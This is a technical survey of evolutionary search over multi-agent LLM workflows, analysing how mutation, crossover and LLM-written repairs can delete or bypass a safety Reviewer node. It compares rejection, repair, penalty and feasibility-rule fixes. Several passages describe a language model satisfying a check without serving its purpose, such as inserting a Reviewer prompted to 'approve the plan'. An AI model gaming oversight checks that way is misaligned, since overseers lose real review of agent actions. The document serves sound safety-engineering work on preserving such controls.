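*MermaidFlow* applies constraint-preserving mutation to agent workflows. Each node has a name, a type and attributes such as a role or a prompt. The type specifies the node's inputs and outputs, and labelled edges show what passes between nodes. Besides the PROBLEM and RETURN nodes, there are types for general model calls, writing and running code, testing code, and combining several answers into one. The set S contains every workflow that satisfies the structural constraints, including matching types and full connectivity.

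Five rules change a single workflow, and a sixth recombines two. In the table, a, b, c and v are nodes.

| Rule | Change | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Node substitution | change the attributes of v, such as its prompt | none |
| Node addition | replace a → b with a → v → b | T_out(a) = T_in(v) and T_out(v) = T_in(b) |
| Edge rewiring | replace a → b with a → c or with c → b | T_out(a) = T_in(c) or T_out(c) = T_in(b) |
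| Node deletion | replace a → v → b with a → b | T_out(a) = T_in(b) |
| Subgraph mutation | replace one part of the workflow with another | the types at the inputs and outputs match |

Lemma 4.1 states that S is closed under these operations:

for every G in S and every operator O, O(G) is in S.

The rest follows by induction. The seed G₀ is in S. If Gₜ is in S, then by the lemma Gₜ₊₁ = Oₜ(Gₜ) is also in S. The search therefore stays in S however many mutations it makes.

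In practice, a language model writes the new workflow, and nothing forces it to follow the rules. A checker therefore tests the text, and if it finds a fault the program prompts the model again. The checker compiles the diagram to catch syntax errors and runs five further checks:

- W1: the workflow has a PROBLEM node and a RETURN node.
- W2: every node is on a path that starts at PROBLEM and ends at RETURN.
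- W3: PROBLEM and RETURN have the type Interface.
- W4: every node has one of the permitted types.
- W5: every node that combines answers has at least two incoming edges.

With GPT-4o-mini as both the designer and the underlying model, *MermaidFlow*'s workflows averaged 80.75% on two mathematics and two programming benchmarks. The best competing method, MaAS, averaged 79.35%, and AFlow, which edits Python code, averaged 78.67%. On a set of hard mathematics problems, MermaidFlow scored 55.42% and AFlow 52.81%. On one of the programming benchmarks, MermaidFlow led MaAS by only 0.14 points. MermaidFlow differs from AFlow in its representation, its edits and its use of a language model to choose among candidates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraints. The benchmarks measure only how many problems the workflows solve, not whether a safeguard in a seed design survives.

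### A counterexample to the lemma

The induction is sound if the lemma holds for every single step, but the printed rules don't guarantee that. Take the workflow

PROBLEM → A → B → RETURN

and let all the types be equal. The rewiring rule allows the search to replace A → B with A → RETURN, because the output type of A matches the input type of RETURN. The result is

PROBLEM → A → RETURN
B → RETURN

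B no longer has any input, so no path from PROBLEM reaches it. The workflow therefore fails W2 and lies outside S. Node addition can also break a constraint. A new node that combines answers gets only one incoming edge, so it fails W5.

The lemma would be true by definition if an operation counted as valid only when its result is in S. The system already relies on its checker, not on the form of the rules, to keep the search inside S, so the protection is only as good as the checks. The printed algorithm returns the model's last attempt even if every attempt has failed. None of W1 to W5 tests for cycles or compares the types at the two ends of an edge, although the definition of S requires matching types and the paper also says the space excludes cycles.

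Application conditions can repair the rewiring rule. The rule may replace a → b with a → c only if b has another incoming edge and no path leads from c to a. The second condition prevents the new edge from closing a cycle. In a graph without cycles, W2 holds as long as every node except PROBLEM has an incoming edge and every node except RETURN has an outgoing one. A path traced backwards from any node can't repeat itself, so it must end, and it can end only at PROBLEM. Likewise, a path traced forwards can end only at RETURN. After the change, b still has an input and a still has an output, so W2 still holds. If b combines answers, it must keep at least two other inputs to satisfy W5. Replacing a → b with c → b requires that a has another outgoing edge and that no path leads from b to c.

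### How the deletion rule can remove the Reviewer

Even if every rule preserved S, the Reviewer would not be safe. In the running example, the path Planner → Reviewer → Executor matches the left side of the deletion rule. The Planner puts out text and the Executor accepts text, so the condition holds, and the offspring is

PROBLEM → Planner → Executor → RETURN

This workflow passes all five checks. Its PROBLEM and RETURN nodes are present and have the right types, every node is connected, every type is permitted, and no node combines answers. The system also encourages this edit, since "Deleting unnecessary nodes from the graph" is one of the three kinds of edit offered in the prompt for changing a single workflow. The model is given only scores and records of failed tasks, so it may well treat a Reviewer that seldom changes the answer as unnecessary.

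An application condition can forbid the deletion. The program may delete v only if

v is not a Reviewer, or every path from PROBLEM to the Executor through v also contains another Reviewer.

To see that this is enough, suppose that every path to the Executor in the parent contains a Reviewer, and consider any path to the Executor in the offspring. If it doesn't use the new edge a → b, it was already in the parent and so contains a Reviewer. If it does use the new edge, putting v back between a and b gives a path in the parent. That path contains a Reviewer other than v, either because v was not a Reviewer or because of the condition, and that Reviewer is still in the offspring. The running example has only one Reviewer, so the program can't delete it, but if a design has two in a row, the search can remove either one.

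This condition concerns paths of any length, so the fixed-size patterns in Kosiol and colleagues' graph constraints can't express it in general. An engineer can run a path search before each deletion, which is fast on small graphs, or adopt a stricter, local constraint that every edge into an Executor must start at a Reviewer. With the local constraint, each rule needs only a small extra condition.

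| Rule | Extra condition |
|---|---|
| Node substitution | v is not a Reviewer |
| Node addition | if b is an Executor, v is a Reviewer; if v is an Executor, a is a Reviewer |
| Edge rewiring | if the new edge ends at an Executor, it starts at a Reviewer |
| Node deletion | if b is an Executor, a is a Reviewer |
| Subgraph mutation | every new edge into an Executor starts at a Reviewer |

Under these conditions, no mutation can create an edge into an Executor from any node other than a Reviewer, so the local constraint holds in every descendant of a compliant seed. Like the types described earlier, the conditions also prevent the search from putting even a harmless formatting step between the Reviewer and the Executor.

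The condition on node substitution prevents the search from rewriting the Reviewer's prompt so that it approves everything, whereas the other conditions protect the Reviewer's position. It also prevents the search from improving the prompt. An engineer could permit some edits, such as adding items to a checklist, but would then need a precise rule for which edits are acceptable.

All of this assumes that a program can recognise a Reviewer. In *MermaidFlow*, the Planner and the Reviewer would both be general model calls and would differ only in their role labels, which node substitution can change, so the Reviewer would need its own node type. If the Reviewer's output also had its own type, the deletion rule as printed would prevent the Reviewer's removal, because the Executor would not accept a draft plan from the Planner. The checker would then have to compare types along every edge, because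 the language model that writes the offspring might not follow the rule.

### Searching over configurations

EvoMAS restricts the search more simply, by limiting what a design can contain. The search edits only a configuration file, and a fixed interpreter does everything else. The interpreter orders the agents so that each runs after those it depends on, passes their outputs along and returns the last agent's output.

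This makes nearly every design executable. *Evolutionary Generation of Multi-Agent Systems* (Hu, Trager and colleagues, 2026) reports that 98.9% of the systems EvoMAS generated ran without structural or runtime failures on a set of hard reasoning problems, and 98.4% on a set of 500 software-repair tasks. For MAS-GPT, which generates code, the rates were 71.5% on the same reasoning problems and 1.2% on a different set of repair tasks. EvoMAS also performed well under this restriction. It solved 58.7% of the reasoning problems, compared with 48.2% for the best earlier evolutionary method, and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 it solved 79.1% of the 500 repair tasks.

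A configuration that runs may still lack a safeguard. If the Reviewer is one of the agents in the file, mutation can change its prompt, model, tools and connections. The mutation prompt includes an instruction not to add or remove agents, but this doesn't prevent the language model from doing so.

Several of the seeds that EvoMAS started from were teams of agents that reviewed one another's work or debated. Hu and colleagues found that the number of agents fell by about 70% from the seeds to the evolved designs, and the density of connections by about 95%. The step that adapts a seed to a new task can also change the team, so the drop doesn't show that mutations violated the instruction. In some cases the search also created new agents to verify the work of others. But fitness included a penalty for tokens and time, and the paper reports no constraint that required any particular reviewer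 to stay, so a safeguard in the seeds had no more protection than any other agent.

Engineers could protect the review step more strongly by building it into the interpreter, which the search can't change. If every command had to go through the step before running, no mutation of the configuration could remove it, bypass it or edit its prompt. The search could still improve the rest of the design, but not the review.

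## Why crossover can break a constraint that both parents satisfy

Crossover joins part of one design to part of another. Each part may depend on something that stays behind in its old design, so a child can violate a constraint that both of its parents satisfy. Take these two parents:

Parent 1: PROBLEM → Planner → Reviewer → Executor → RETURN
Parent 2: PROBLEM → Reviewer → Planner → Executor → RETURN

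Parent 1 is the seed design. In Parent 2, the Reviewer reads the task before the Planner does and can reject a dangerous request. In both designs, every path from PROBLEM to the Executor passes through the Reviewer, so both are compliant.

The crossover rule in *MermaidFlow* applies to two workflows that share a node, and it swaps the subgraphs rooted at that node, provided the types match. The subgraph rooted at the Planner is the Planner and everything downstream of it. The swap therefore produces

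Child 1: PROBLEM → Planner → Executor → RETURN
Child 2: PROBLEM → Reviewer → Planner → Reviewer → Executor → RETURN

Child 2 has two Reviewers and Child 1 has none. Child 1 still passes all five of *MermaidFlow*'s checks, and its types match because every node takes and returns text. The rule also requires both children to belong to the set S of valid workflows, but a workflow can belong to S without having a Reviewer. Child 1 would therefore be a legal offspring even if the lemma that S is closed under the operators is true.

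The type check covers only the new edge, from PROBLEM to the Planner, while the constraint concerns whole paths. For parent i, let

- Aᵢ mean that every path from PROBLEM to the Planner contains a Reviewer
- Bᵢ mean that every path from the Planner to the Executor contains a Reviewer.

If both were false, an unreviewed path to the Planner could continue along an unreviewed path to the Executor. So when all paths run through the Planner, a parent is compliant exactly when Aᵢ or Bᵢ is true. Two compliant parents give

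(A₁ or B₁) and (A₂ or B₂),

but Child 1 needs (A₁ or B₂), which doesn't follow. Here only B₁ and A₂ are true, and Child 1 inherits the other two halves. The same reasoning shows that a swap at the Planner can't spoil both children. If A₁ and B₂ are false, then B₁ and A₂ must be true, and Child 2 inherits both.

The swap is dangerous only when the parents satisfy the constraint in different ways. Suppose a share q of the designs have a Reviewer only before the Planner, and the rest have one only after it. If a child takes its first half from one random design and its second half from another, it has no Reviewer with probability q(1 − q). That is 9% when q is 0.1 and 25% when q is 0.5. *MermaidFlow* uses crossover with a probability of only 10%, to keep its experiments stable. At that rate, if 25% of crossovers lost the Reviewer, 2.5% of all offspring would lack one because of crossover, slightly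 more than the 2% loss per generation assumed earlier for mutation. Keeping all designs alike would avoid this, but crossover between similar designs achieves little.

### Marking text as reviewed or unreviewed

One remedy is to put the missing information into the types by replacing "text" with two types, "reviewed" and "unreviewed". PROBLEM outputs unreviewed text, the Reviewer turns unreviewed text into reviewed text, and the Executor accepts only reviewed text. Every other node outputs the type it receives. On any path from PROBLEM to the Executor, the type starts as "unreviewed" and must end as "reviewed". Only a Reviewer can change it, so every such path contains a Reviewer. Checking each edge is therefore enough to establish the global constraint.

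The Planner in Parent 1 now takes unreviewed text and the Planner in Parent 2 takes reviewed text. To make Child 1, the search would have to connect PROBLEM to the Planner from Parent 2, but their types don't match.

The price is that some harmless offspring become illegal too. The two parents can also swap at the Reviewer, which gives four new designs in all. (A swap at the Executor just reproduces the parents.)

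| Swap at | Offspring | Compliant? | Legal under the new types? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | PROBLEM → Planner → Executor → RETURN | no | no |
| Planner | PROBLEM → Reviewer → Planner → Reviewer → Executor → RETURN | yes | no |
| Reviewer | PROBLEM → Planner → Reviewer → Planner → Executor → RETURN | yes | yes |
| Reviewer | PROBLEM → Reviewer → Executor → RETURN | yes | yes |

The new types exclude two designs, but only one violates the constraint. The other, which has two Reviewers, is illegal because *MermaidFlow*'s rules require types to match exactly, and the design's Planner takes unreviewed text as input. A checker that also accepted reviewed text for such inputs would allow this design.

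Matches between outputs and inputs become rarer as labels are added. An engineer might also want to mark text as secret or public, and as coming from a trusted or an untrusted source. With k such yes-or-no labels, "text" becomes 2ᵏ types. If the labels are independent and each value is equally common, a randomly chosen output and input match with probability 1/2ᵏ, which is one in eight for three labels.

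Restricting crossover can also improve a search, because many of the excluded offspring would have been poor. Cartesian genetic programming stores a program as a list of numbered nodes, and ordinary crossover can split a node. *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025) found that search improved when crossover had to keep nodes whole. That restriction protects working parts, but one that protects a Reviewer may not improve the search.

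The "reviewed" label is also weak because it means only that the text derives from something a Reviewer saw. In Parent 2, the Planner writes its plan after the review, so no Reviewer has seen the plan itself. The stricter typing described earlier, in which the Executor accepts only what comes directly from a Reviewer, rules out both Parent 2 and the third design in the table, where a second Planner follows the Reviewer.

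### A limit on the whole design

Crossover can also break a constraint on a total. Suppose that at most one node in a design may have write permission, and leave the Reviewer aside for the moment:

Parent 3: PROBLEM → Logger (write) → Planner → Answerer → RETURN
Parent 4: PROBLEM → Planner → Executor (write) → RETURN

Parent 3 saves each task to a log and replies in text, while Parent 4 carries out its plan. Each has one node that can write. Swapping at the Planner gives

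PROBLEM → Logger (write) → Planner → Executor (write) → RETURN
PROBLEM → Planner → Answerer → RETURN

The first child has two nodes that can write, and the second has none.

In general, let uᵢ be the number of writing nodes upstream of the swap in parent i and dᵢ the number downstream, and let b be the limit. The children have u₁ + d₂ and u₂ + d₁ writing nodes, and

(u₁ + d₂) + (u₂ + d₁) = (u₁ + d₁) + (u₂ + d₂) ≤ 2b.

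Crossover only redistributes the permissions, but one child can end up with as many as 2b. The types on the edges don't prevent this, because they describe the data that passes between nodes, while the limit applies to the nodes' permissions. A program can catch this by counting the finished child's permissions in one pass over the nodes. Alternatively, an engineer can restrict in advance where the permission may go. Allowing it only downstream of the Planner, for example, would make Parent 3 illegal.

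### Crossover as an operation on graphs

Graph transformation offers more exact definitions of crossover, and with them proofs about what the children inherit. Kosiol, John and Taentzer (2024), in *A generic construction for crossovers of graph-like structures*, present a construction that doesn't depend on what the graphs represent. Applied to workflows, it has four steps:

1. Fix the part that every design must contain, here PROBLEM and RETURN.
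2. Split each parent into two pieces that both contain the fixed part and together cover the whole parent. The pieces may overlap.
3. Choose a crossover point, which is a subgraph that the overlaps in both parents have in common. It will appear only once in each child.
4. Glue the first piece of each parent to the second piece of the other along the crossover point.

The swap that produced Child 1 is an example of this. The two pieces of each parent share three nodes, PROBLEM, RETURN and the Planner, which form the crossover point.

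The construction guarantees that both children are correctly typed and keep the fixed part intact. It works however the program splits the parents, because the fixed part alone can always serve as the crossover point. The guarantee doesn't cover any constraint beyond the types. Thölke and Kosiol (2022), in *A multiplicity-preserving crossover operator on graphs*, demonstrate this with the assignment of features to classes. From two valid assignments, the generic construction can produce one valid child and one that has an empty class and a feature in two classes.

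Their own operator, "secure crossover", prevents such violations when the constraints are multiplicities, the limits on how many edges of each kind a node may have. It makes one useful child at a time, because finding a split that makes both children valid would take much more computation. The program first copies a part of parent G in which every node keeps at least its minimum number of edges. It then works through parent H, choosing what to add and which nodes to merge with nodes from G. If an added edge would take a node over its maximum, the program can omit the edge, merge it with a matching edge from G, or delete an edge from G to make room. Finally, it removes any added node that still has too few edges, along with any other nodes that fall below their minimum as a result.

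Thölke and Kosiol prove that if both parents satisfy the multiplicities, so does the child. They also prove that secure crossover can still produce every valid design from some pair of valid parents. This is a stronger result than Horcas and colleagues established for their mutation operators. If a parent already has a node with too few edges, secure crossover doesn't make the shortage worse. The result covers only validity, but some evidence suggests that validity helps the search. In a small evaluation that Thölke and Kosiol cite from parallel work, adding crossover to mutation improved the search only when the program immediately repaired the violations that crossover introduced. Without repair, crossover made the search worse.

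Multiplicities cannot express the Reviewer constraint in its general form, because they count the edges at a node and don't follow paths. In Parents 1 and 2 and in Child 1, every node has at most one edge in and one edge out, so secure crossover could return Child 1. It does preserve the stricter, local constraint that every edge into an Executor starts at a Reviewer, because the type graph can leave out all other edges into an Executor. It can also preserve the limit on write permission if the engineer adds a single "write permission" node to the fixed part, draws an edge to it from each node that holds the permission, and sets the maximum number of such edges to one.

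### What crossover preserves about paths

*On the Preservation of Input/Output Directed Graph Informativeness under Crossover* (Pape, Schaffer and colleagues, 2024) directly studies paths in graphs that connect input nodes to output nodes. These graphs could represent neural networks, circuits or water systems. To cross two graphs, a program cuts each into an input part and an output part. The two cuts must sever the same number of edges in each direction. The program then attaches the input part of one graph to the output part of the other by pairing up the severed edges.

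The child is always another graph of the same kind, and if neither parent has a loop, neither does the child. But Pape and colleagues prove that even if each parent has a path from every input to every output, the child may have no path from any input to any output. Their smallest example uses parents with one input and one output each. The first parent also has a node that feeds the output but receives nothing, and the second has a node that receives the input but feeds nothing. Crossover can connect the first parent's input to the node that feeds nothing, and the node that receives nothing to the second parent's output, which leaves no path from input to output. Pairing the same severed edges differently would have given a connected child.

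Two conditions together prevent this. First, every intermediate node in both parents must lie on a path from an input to an output, which for workflows is *MermaidFlow*'s check W2. Second, the cuts must be contiguous. This means that in the input part the child receives, an input must reach every intermediate node without leaving that part, and in the output part, every intermediate node must reach an output without leaving that part. Every intermediate node in the child then also lies on a path from an input to an output. If every input of the first parent reached some output, every input of the child does too. But even if every input reached every output in both parents, this may not hold in the child, because the new connections can lead all the paths from one input to the same output.

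The two parents in the running example meet both conditions. If we cut Parent 1 just after PROBLEM and Parent 2 just after its Reviewer, each cut severs one forward edge, no node is stray, and both cuts are contiguous. Every node of the child lies on a path from PROBLEM to RETURN, as the theorem guarantees, but the child is again the one with no Reviewer. It can break the Reviewer constraint because that constraint forbids certain paths, and the results of Pape and colleagues guarantee only that certain paths exist.

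Thölke and Kosiol mention an earlier operator, by Niehaus, that uses heuristics to make certain reachability properties more likely to survive crossover. A similar heuristic might make crossover remove the Reviewer less often, but it wouldn't guarantee that the Reviewer stays.

### Crossover by a language model

In practice, *MermaidFlow* uses a language model for crossover instead of a program that swaps subgraphs. The model receives both parent graphs with their prompts and scores, and writes a new graph. Its instructions suggest merging effective sections, typically at interface or ensemble nodes, as well as adding nodes and removing "inefficient components". In the example that *MermaidFlow* presents in detail, one parent had introduced a step that tests code, the other had a more varied set of agents proposing solutions, and the child had both.

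Unlike a graph operator, a language model can identify a safeguard node from its name and prompt. Given Parents 1 and 2, it might well keep a Reviewer because both parents include one. But it can also merge the two designs exactly as the subgraph swap did, or remove the Reviewer as one of the inefficient components.

GRAFT, the system by Ebrahimi and colleagues, is built around this kind of crossover. Each design is a Python program, and its fitness is its accuracy on a fixed set of 128 validation tasks. GRAFT picks each parent by a tournament among three designs. It then gives a language model both programs, their scores, other strong designs from the population, and records of up to three successful and six failed runs per parent. Each record includes the agent's answer and any error message, but not the correct answer. The records come from the runs that produced the fitness score, so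 they require no further testing.

The model writes a complete new program, with instructions to combine useful mechanisms from the parents, address the failures in the records and add something new, so crossover and mutation happen in one step. A limited number of revision passes then check how the child recombines its parents and how it is implemented. If the child fails when GRAFT tests it, the system tries again a limited number of times and discards the child if it still fails. GRAFT then fills the five places in the population with the most accurate of the parents and surviving children. Selection uses no other score, and the published method has no safety constraint.

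Ebrahimi and colleagues tested GRAFT on six sets of reasoning and programming tasks, with Qwen3.5-35B as both the designer and the underlying model. The designs it found averaged 82.0% on held-out tasks. The best competing method, SwarmAgentic, averaged 72.2%, although it could evaluate 50 designs and GRAFT only about 30. AFlow averaged 71.5%, and Meta Agent Search 67.1%. Much of GRAFT's 9.8-point lead over SwarmAgentic comes from one set of difficult calculation questions, on which GRAFT scored 96.5% and SwarmAgentic 53.8%. Over the other five sets, the lead averages about 3.3 points. The ranking also changes with the models. On a set of abstract puzzles with Llama 3.1 8B as the underlying model, Meta Agent Search scored 14.2% and GRAFT 8.3%.

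To find out what the execution records contribute, Ebrahimi and colleagues ran the same search without them. The designer still saw both parents' code and scores.

| Task set | Without execution records | With execution records |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics in several languages | 56.7% | 91.6% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC) | 56.7% | 58.0% |

They attribute the large gain in mathematics to errors that the records made obvious. For example, many answers had the wrong data type, and one conversion step in the program fixed them all. The records made little difference on the abstract puzzles, where failures seldom share a simple cause. Both versions of the search used two parents, so the comparison doesn't measure how much crossover contributes.

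The records can also help a check survive. Ebrahimi and colleagues give the example of a puzzle in which the agent must combine four numbers to make 24. One parent checks only that the result equals 24, so for the numbers 1, 3, 4 and 6 it accepts 6 × 4, which leaves out two of them. The designer, which could see the failed runs, kept that check and added another requiring the answer to use each number once. Both checks raise the score. A Reviewer meant to stop rare disasters may fare worse, because if the validation tasks contain no disasters, the records can show good plans it rejected but no disasters it prevented.

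### Why a guarantee needs a check on the child

A preservation theorem for crossover has the form

for all compliant G₁ and G₂, and every child H that the operator can produce from them, H is compliant.

The definition of a graph operator determines which children are possible, and a proof can cover them all. A language model that samples its output can in principle write any program, including one without a Reviewer, so the statement is false for the model alone. Better instructions can make violations rarer, but even a low rate adds up over a search, as it does with mutation. *MermaidFlow* sets the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness. A proof still isn't possible, because nobody has a description of the model that would let them derive its output for every pair of parents.

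GRAFT's revision passes cover the recombination and the code, but not whether the child still satisfies the constraint. The test that follows measures only whether the program runs and how many tasks it solves, so Child 1 would pass if its code ran.

A guarantee becomes possible when a checker for the constraint sits between the model and the population. Define a new operator that returns

H, if the checker accepts H
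G₁, otherwise.

If the checker never accepts a non-compliant design, every H that the operator returns is compliant, and G₁ was already compliant. This proof holds for any language model and any prompt, so the guarantee depends entirely on the checker. For a workflow graph, the dominance check described earlier is enough. GRAFT's designs are Python programs, so a checker would first have to determine from the code which calls can lead to the Executor.

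## Rejecting, repairing or penalising offspring that break a constraint

When a checker finds offspring that break a constraint, the search can discard them, edit them until they comply, or keep them with a lower score. The choice affects how much computation the search needs, which designs it can reach, and whether an agent that breaks the constraint ever runs.

### Rejection

Rejection is the simplest treatment:

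1. Make an offspring from the parents.
2. Run the checker on it.
3. If it complies, test it and let it compete for a place in the population. Otherwise discard it and return to step 1.

Researchers in evolutionary computation also call rejection the "death penalty". If each attempt complies with probability p, independently of the others, the search needs an average of 1/p attempts for each compliant offspring. In the earlier example, mutations that broke the constraint 2% of the time left only 36% of lines with a Reviewer after 50 generations. Rejection would have kept a Reviewer in every line, and the search would have needed an average of 1/0.98 ≈ 1.02 attempts per offspring. For crossovers that lose the Reviewer a quarter of the time, it would need 1.33.

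Rejection nevertheless has a poor reputation. *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms* (Coello Coello, 2002) describes it as easy and computationally efficient, but suited only to problems in which valid solutions form a convex and fairly large part of the search space. Rejection makes no use of the solutions it discards. The survey includes a comparison on designing reliable systems under tight constraints, in which a penalty that adapted during the search led to better solutions than rejection. Rejection also fails when a random starting population contains no valid solution, because every member then has a fitness of zero. That problem doesn't arise when people write starting designs that meet the constraints.

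The costs are more favourable for agents because writing a design is much cheaper than testing one. Let g be the cost of writing and checking an offspring and e the cost of testing it. If the program tests only the offspring that pass the check, each compliant offspring costs g/p + e. If it tests every offspring, each compliant one costs (g + e)/p. The table uses e = $60, Li and colleagues' figure for one simple agent on ALFWorld, and assumes g = $0.10.

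| Share of offspring that comply | Check first | Test everything |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $60.11 | $66.78 |
| 50% | $60.20 | $120.20 |
| 10% | $61.00 | $601.00 |
| 1% | $70.00 | $6,010.00 |

Rejecting a design saves test runs only if the checker can decide without running the agent, as the dominance check can. Checking a limit on the agent's failure rate requires test runs, so a rejected design may need as many as an accepted one.

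### Repair

Repair edits a non-compliant offspring until it complies. For the local constraint that every edge into an Executor starts at a Reviewer, a few lines of code are enough:

for each edge u → Executor where u is not a Reviewer, replace it with u → Reviewer → Executor.

One pass repairs the whole design because every edge into an Executor now starts at a Reviewer. The search discards no offspring, so it needs only one attempt for each.

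However, repair can turn many different offspring into the same design. If a mutation deletes the Reviewer from the seed, repair puts it back and recreates the seed. Repairing the crossover offspring PROBLEM → Planner → Executor → RETURN also recreates the seed. The program should therefore check whether it has already scored a repaired design before testing it. Repair also favours one layout, in this case a Reviewer immediately before the Executor, and Coello Coello warns that a strong bias of this kind can harm the search.

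Whoever sets up the search must also choose whether repaired designs replace the originals in the population. In Lamarckian repair they do, and their descendants inherit the fix. In Baldwinian repair, the original stays in the population but receives the repaired version's fitness. Some searches mix the two by replacing only some of the originals. Coello Coello reports a rule by Orvosh and Davis that combinatorial problems go best when 5% of repaired solutions replace their originals, while Michalewicz found 15% best for numerical problems with nonlinear constraints. Both figures are rules of thumb from problems very unlike agent design.

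For a safety constraint, there is a strong reason to replace every design that breaks it with the repaired version. Under the 5% rule, most of these designs stay in the population unrepaired, each with the score of its repaired version. If the search returns the fittest member, it can return an agent that breaks the constraint and that nobody has tested.

A language model's repair can satisfy the constraint as written without serving its purpose. If the model is told that a path reaches the Executor without passing a Reviewer, it might add a Reviewer whose prompt is "approve the plan", and the checker would accept it. A fixed procedure that always inserts the same tested Reviewer, with a prompt the search can't edit, avoids this problem.

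*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a search over programs that maintain an agent's record of its situation, in which a language model repairs infeasible programs. The system evaluates each new program and, if it is infeasible, has the model revise it up to three times using feedback. Only the version with the highest fitness joins the population. To enforce a safety constraint, the system would have to check each program before first running it and exclude non-compliant versions from the final choice, however high their fitness.

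### Penalties

A penalty leaves the offspring as it is and lowers its score:

φ(x) = f(x) − r · v(x),

where f is the ordinary fitness, v measures the violation and r is the penalty factor. The measure can be the number of broken constraints or the distance from compliance, such as the number of edits a repair would need. Coello Coello cites a study by Richardson and colleagues in which penalties that used distance worked better than those that only counted broken constraints. Some methods also raise r as the search goes on, so that it explores freely at first and becomes strict later.

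Choosing r is hard. The usual advice, the minimum penalty rule, is to set the penalty just high enough that an invalid solution can't score best. A lower penalty leaves the search spending its time among invalid solutions. If the penalty is much higher, the search can't pass through invalid solutions to get from one group of valid solutions to another.

This advice is risky for agents. Suppose a design with a Reviewer solves 80% of tasks and one without it solves 85%. A penalty of 6 points puts the compliant design ahead by one point. But if the program tests each design on its own random sample of 128 tasks, the difference in scores has a standard error of about 4.7 points, so the non-compliant design still wins about 42% of the time. A penalty of 20 points would nearly always be enough here, but not against a later design that gained 25 points by dropping the Reviewer.

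Distance from compliance is also a poor measure of danger. A design with one unreviewed edge into the Executor is one edit away from compliance, but every harmful plan may reach the Executor through that edge.

The most serious drawback is that the program has to run the agent to compute f(x). Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2022), in *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?*, study problems in which a single bad trial can do irreversible damage, such as breaking a machine or injuring a patient. One of their examples is a search for the best electrical stimulation for rats with spinal cord injuries, where unsafe stimulation could set back their recovery. Such a search has a "safety budget", the number of unsafe trials allowed, which can be zero. Agents with real tools raise the same problem, because a design without a Reviewer could delete files or send messages during its fitness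 test. Simulated tools reduce the danger, provided the agent can't get outside the simulation.

In the problems that Kim and colleagues study, nobody can be sure a candidate is unsafe without trying it. Their earlier survey, *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021), describes one evolutionary method that predicts a candidate's safety from the most similar candidates already tried, and another that tries each candidate and then excludes the unsafe ones from the population. Similarity would be a poor predictor for agents, since one extra edge can bypass the Reviewer. But a structural checker can detect a broken structural constraint without running the agent, so a search that enforces such a constraint can have a safety budget of zero and keep to it.

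### Feasibility rules and stochastic ranking

Kalyanmoy Deb proposed a way to avoid choosing a penalty factor. When a tournament compares two designs, three rules decide the winner:

- If only one design complies, it wins.
- If both comply, the one with the higher fitness wins.
- If neither complies, the one with the smaller violation wins.

The program doesn't need to run a non-compliant design, because the comparison never uses its fitness. The rules also allow non-compliant designs to stay in the population, where a later mutation might turn one into a good compliant design. This seldom happens once most designs comply. If 10% of the population is non-compliant, a tournament between two randomly drawn designs picks a non-compliant parent only 1% of the time. If replacement follows the same rules and keeps the N best designs, N compliant designs are enough to push out every non-compliant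 one. A search that starts with compliant seeds will therefore behave much as it would under rejection.

Stochastic ranking, by Runarsson and Yao, gives non-compliant designs a better chance of ranking highly. *A Comparison of Constraint Handling Techniques for Dynamic Constrained Optimization Problems* (2018) describes it as a sort that passes through the population repeatedly, swapping neighbouring designs that are in the wrong order. For each pair, the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1. It compares the designs by fitness if both comply or if u is less than a chosen value P_f, and otherwise by how much they violate the constraints. The sort ends after a pass without swaps, or after as many passes as there are designs.

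Setting P_f to 0 gives the same order as Deb's rules, and setting it to 1 ignores the constraints. At values in between, a non-compliant design with high fitness can move ahead of a compliant one by chance. This can help the search cross a region of non-compliant designs, but the program has to run such designs to measure their fitness.

### What theory establishes about repair and feasibility rules

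*Estimation of Hitting Time by Hitting Probability for Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms* (He, Chong and Yao, 2025) compares feasibility rules with repair on the knapsack problem, where the task is to pick the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. The algorithm keeps one solution, flips each of its n yes-or-no choices with probability 1/n, and never accepts a worse result. Greedy repair fixes an overweight knapsack by keeping the items with the most value for their weight.

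They analyse three versions of the problem. In each, item 1 has the best value-to-weight ratio but leaves no room for anything else, and n − 2 small items fit together. The table gives the order of growth of the expected number of generations when the search starts from an empty knapsack.

| Best solution | Feasibility rules | Greedy repair |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 alone or all the small items | at least n² | at most n |
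| All the small items | at most n^(n−2) | at least n^(n−1) |
| Item 1 alone | at least n^(n−1) | at most n |

Whenever a mutation adds item 1, repair removes everything else. This is ideal when item 1 alone is the best solution, but when the small items are better, it leads the search into a trap. To escape, a mutation must drop item 1 and add all the small items at once, which for n = 10 has about a one-in-a-billion chance per generation. Under the feasibility rules, an overweight knapsack is rejected in favour of its valid parent, so the probability of entering the trap is at most of order 1/n. With repair, that probability doesn't shrink as n grows. He and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better.

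Experiments have tended to favour repair. Coello Coello cites tests by Liepins and co-workers in which repair beat other ways of handling constraints in speed and solution quality on varied combinatorial problems. *A Theoretical Assessment of Solution Quality in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2014) cites a similar advantage over penalties on knapsack problems. But it also proves that with greedy repair, or repair that removes items at random, the solution can still be arbitrarily bad after any polynomial number of steps.

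These results come from simple problems and don't predict running times for agents, but a similar trap can arise in agent design. A repair that always puts the Reviewer just before the Executor helps if the best design has that layout, but can hinder the search otherwise.

### How rejection can strand a search

If the search rejects every offspring that breaks a constraint, it can only move from one compliant design to another. If the compliant designs form separate groups that no single edit connects, the search never leaves the group it started in.

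Suppose the specification requires exactly one Planner, exactly one Reviewer, and a Reviewer on every path to the Executor. The available mutations insert one node into an edge or delete one node and join its neighbours. The search starts from the first of these designs, and the second is better:

PROBLEM → Planner → Reviewer → Executor → RETURN
PROBLEM → Reviewer → Planner → Executor → RETURN

Both designs comply, but no sequence of compliant edits turns one into the other. The checker rejects deleting the Planner or the Reviewer, because that leaves none, and rejects inserting another of either, because that makes two. Inserting or deleting any other node doesn't change which of the two comes first, so the Reviewer stays after the Planner throughout the search.

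If the specification allows one or more Reviewers, two edits are enough:

PROBLEM → Planner → Reviewer → Executor → RETURN
PROBLEM → Reviewer → Planner → Reviewer → Executor → RETURN
PROBLEM → Reviewer → Planner → Executor → RETURN

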